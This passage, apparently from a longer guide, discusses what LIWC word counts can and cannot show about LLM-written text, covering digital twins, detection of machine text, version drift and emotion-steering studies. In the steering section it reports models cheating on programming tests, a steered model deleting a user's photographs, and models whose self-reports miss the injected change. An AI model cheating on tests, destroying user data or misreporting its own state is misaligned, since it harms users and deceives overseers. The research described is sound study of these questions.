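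Some researchers hope to use such "digital twins," models that answer in place of particular people, in psychological studies. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had twins write about memories of the COVID-19 pandemic, using newer models such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. They measured how similar each text was to the average embedding of the words in a list, such as one for nostalgia, instead of counting words with LIWC.

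Twins with a full questionnaire profile came closer to the human texts on all five themes than twins with only demographic information, though a gap remained. The fuller profile did not make their English style more human. The human writers named more specific people, places and dates, repeated more words and varied more in how much they wrote than the twins did. Zhang and Ma didn't score function words as LIWC does, but their results suggest that twins will be least reliable for the individual habits of style that LIWC's makers consider most revealing.

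LLM editing can also change how the words people use correlate with their personality traits. In *Secret Keepers* (2024), Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rephrased people's texts or corrected their grammar. Openness correlated with "I" words at −.13 in the original texts, but rephrasing weakened the correlation to between −.07 and −.11, depending on the model. The link between extraversion and affiliation words remained after every kind of rewriting, while the link between neuroticism and anger words disappeared. The researcher with the thousand diarists should therefore ask whether anyone used an LLM to polish their entries, because a weak correlation may otherwise reflect the editing.

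### Detecting machine-written text

Differences in word use can help identify machine-written text. Alsadhan trained a classifier on eight measures: LIWC's four summary variables, three readability formulas and perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts the words of a text. The classifier was right 84 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the author and model. A fine-tuned BERT model that took the texts themselves as input was right 90 to 97 percent of the time.

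Perplexity was often the most useful of the eight measures, especially for Obama's tweets, but LIWC also helped. Claude's imitations of Wordsworth had almost the same median perplexity as the originals (111.29 against 110.80), yet the classifier identified the imitations with 95 percent accuracy, relying most on LIWC's Tone score.

These figures come from favorable conditions, because Alsadhan trained a separate classifier for each author and model and tested it on other texts from the same source. If the only imitations of Trump in a classifier's training data came from GPT-4o, with a median Tone of 75.77, it might learn to label cheerful tweets as fake. It could then mistake Gemini's imitations, with a median of 3.20, for real tweets. A prompt asking for angrier tweets could cause the same error.

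*When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that LLMs that haven't been fine-tuned write longer tweets than people and add too many hashtags. All four models in the study also used more adverbs, contractions, first-person pronouns and verbs for inner states than people did. Fine-tuned versions wrote tweets much more like human ones, so these signs became less useful for detection.

As with lie detection, a larger share of accusations are false when what is being detected is rare. If an LLM wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays and a detector correctly classifies about 95 percent of both the LLM-written and the student-written ones, about a third of the students it flags will be innocent.

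### From a score to a state

Suppose an LLM's diary entries score 2 percent on anxiety, about 15 times the average in the LIWC-22 manual. The prompt may have asked for a nervous narrator, the topic may have been an exam, or the model may have learned in training that diaries are full of worries. The manual's average doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because it measures how often people use anxiety words, not how often a model normally does.

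Many uses of LIWC don't require knowing anything about a model's inner state. The model-written donation appeals were more positive than the human ones, whatever the cause. LIWC is also well suited to detecting drift between versions of a model. A company could give the same 500 prompts to the old and new versions, score the responses with the same LIWC release, and see which categories changed. Scores can also help predict how well a model performs. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) applied LIWC to the reasoning that models wrote while classifying classroom talk, and found that insight and causation words helped separate correct classifications from wrong ones. Researchers can check that claim against the right answers.

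A claim that a model is anxious needs evidence other than word counts. Researchers can compare people's scores with questionnaires, though the match is often weak, but a model's questionnaire answers are themselves doubtful. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Even where the two were significantly related, the probe reading before the question explained only 2.0 percent of the variance in the ratings, while the reading afterwards explained 13.6 percent. Asking any question, even one about the length of the last reply, shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations. Agreement with such ratings would therefore do little to validate a word count.

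Researchers can also compare a model's words with its internal representations of emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get an "emotion vector," a direction in the model's activity. They could then measure how strongly the activity pointed in that direction, or push it that way, which they call steering. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found vectors with a similar positive-to-negative ordering in two openly available models, so such vectors are not unique to Claude.

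Some evidence supports reading the words as signs of these vectors. The "sad" vector made words such as "grief," "tears" and "lonely" more likely, and steering with a vector generally produced text that matched its emotion. LIWC's word counts would probably reflect much of this change.

Steering a model with a vector can also change its behavior without producing clear signs of emotion in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating on the tests. Steering toward "desperate" made it cheat more often, but the transcripts contained no clear signs of emotion. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating and produced signs of emotion, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." LIWC would miss some of these signs because it converts capitals to lower case.

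The vectors also respond to meaning that LIWC doesn't capture. When a user said they felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" vector was more active than when the dose was 1,000 milligrams. The two messages differ by one digit, so LIWC would score them the same.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, counted words in text from open models steered toward a representation of pain. None of 160 completions of the phrase "I feel:" contained a word for physical pain. Words of self-blame, such as "guilty" and "worthless," appeared in none of 10 completions without steering and in 3, 9 and 10 of 10 as the dose rose. Steering toward sadness also raised the count, to 6 of 10 at the third dose, so the count was not specific to pain. In more than half of the matching completions at the two higher doses, the words appeared in lists of options,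 such as "a) Guilty b) Happy," which a dictionary counts the same way as a statement that the model feels guilty.

The pain representation was easy to detect by other means. A probe distinguished it from sadness with at least 98 percent accuracy. It also affected behavior. When one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials under pain and 16 to 29 percent under sadness. Yet its answers never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials in which Ferrara asked it what had changed. An unsteered model that read the steered answers did identify the injected emotion. The text can contain evidence that is missing from the model's own reports, and a reader of whole sentences may find evidence that a word list misses.

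It is also unclear what a "state" would be in a model. A diarist's anxious mood persists whatever she writes about. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a lasting emotional state in a model and didn't find convincing evidence of one. Their vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. They stress that the vectors don't imply any subjective experience.

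A researcher could test whether anxiety words track a model's "nervous" vector, its internal representation of nervousness. The model would write about 200 neutral topics while the researcher steered it toward "nervous" at several strengths, with random vectors of the same size as a control. If only the "nervous" vector raised the LIWC anxiety score, that would show that the vector affects how often the model uses anxiety words. The researcher would then run each prompt many times without steering and check whether the vector was more active in texts with more anxiety words. Because the topic and instructions would be the same in every run of a prompt, neither could produce the correlation. Even a strong correlation would connect the words only to the model's representation of nervousness, which is also active when the model writes about a nervous character in a novel.
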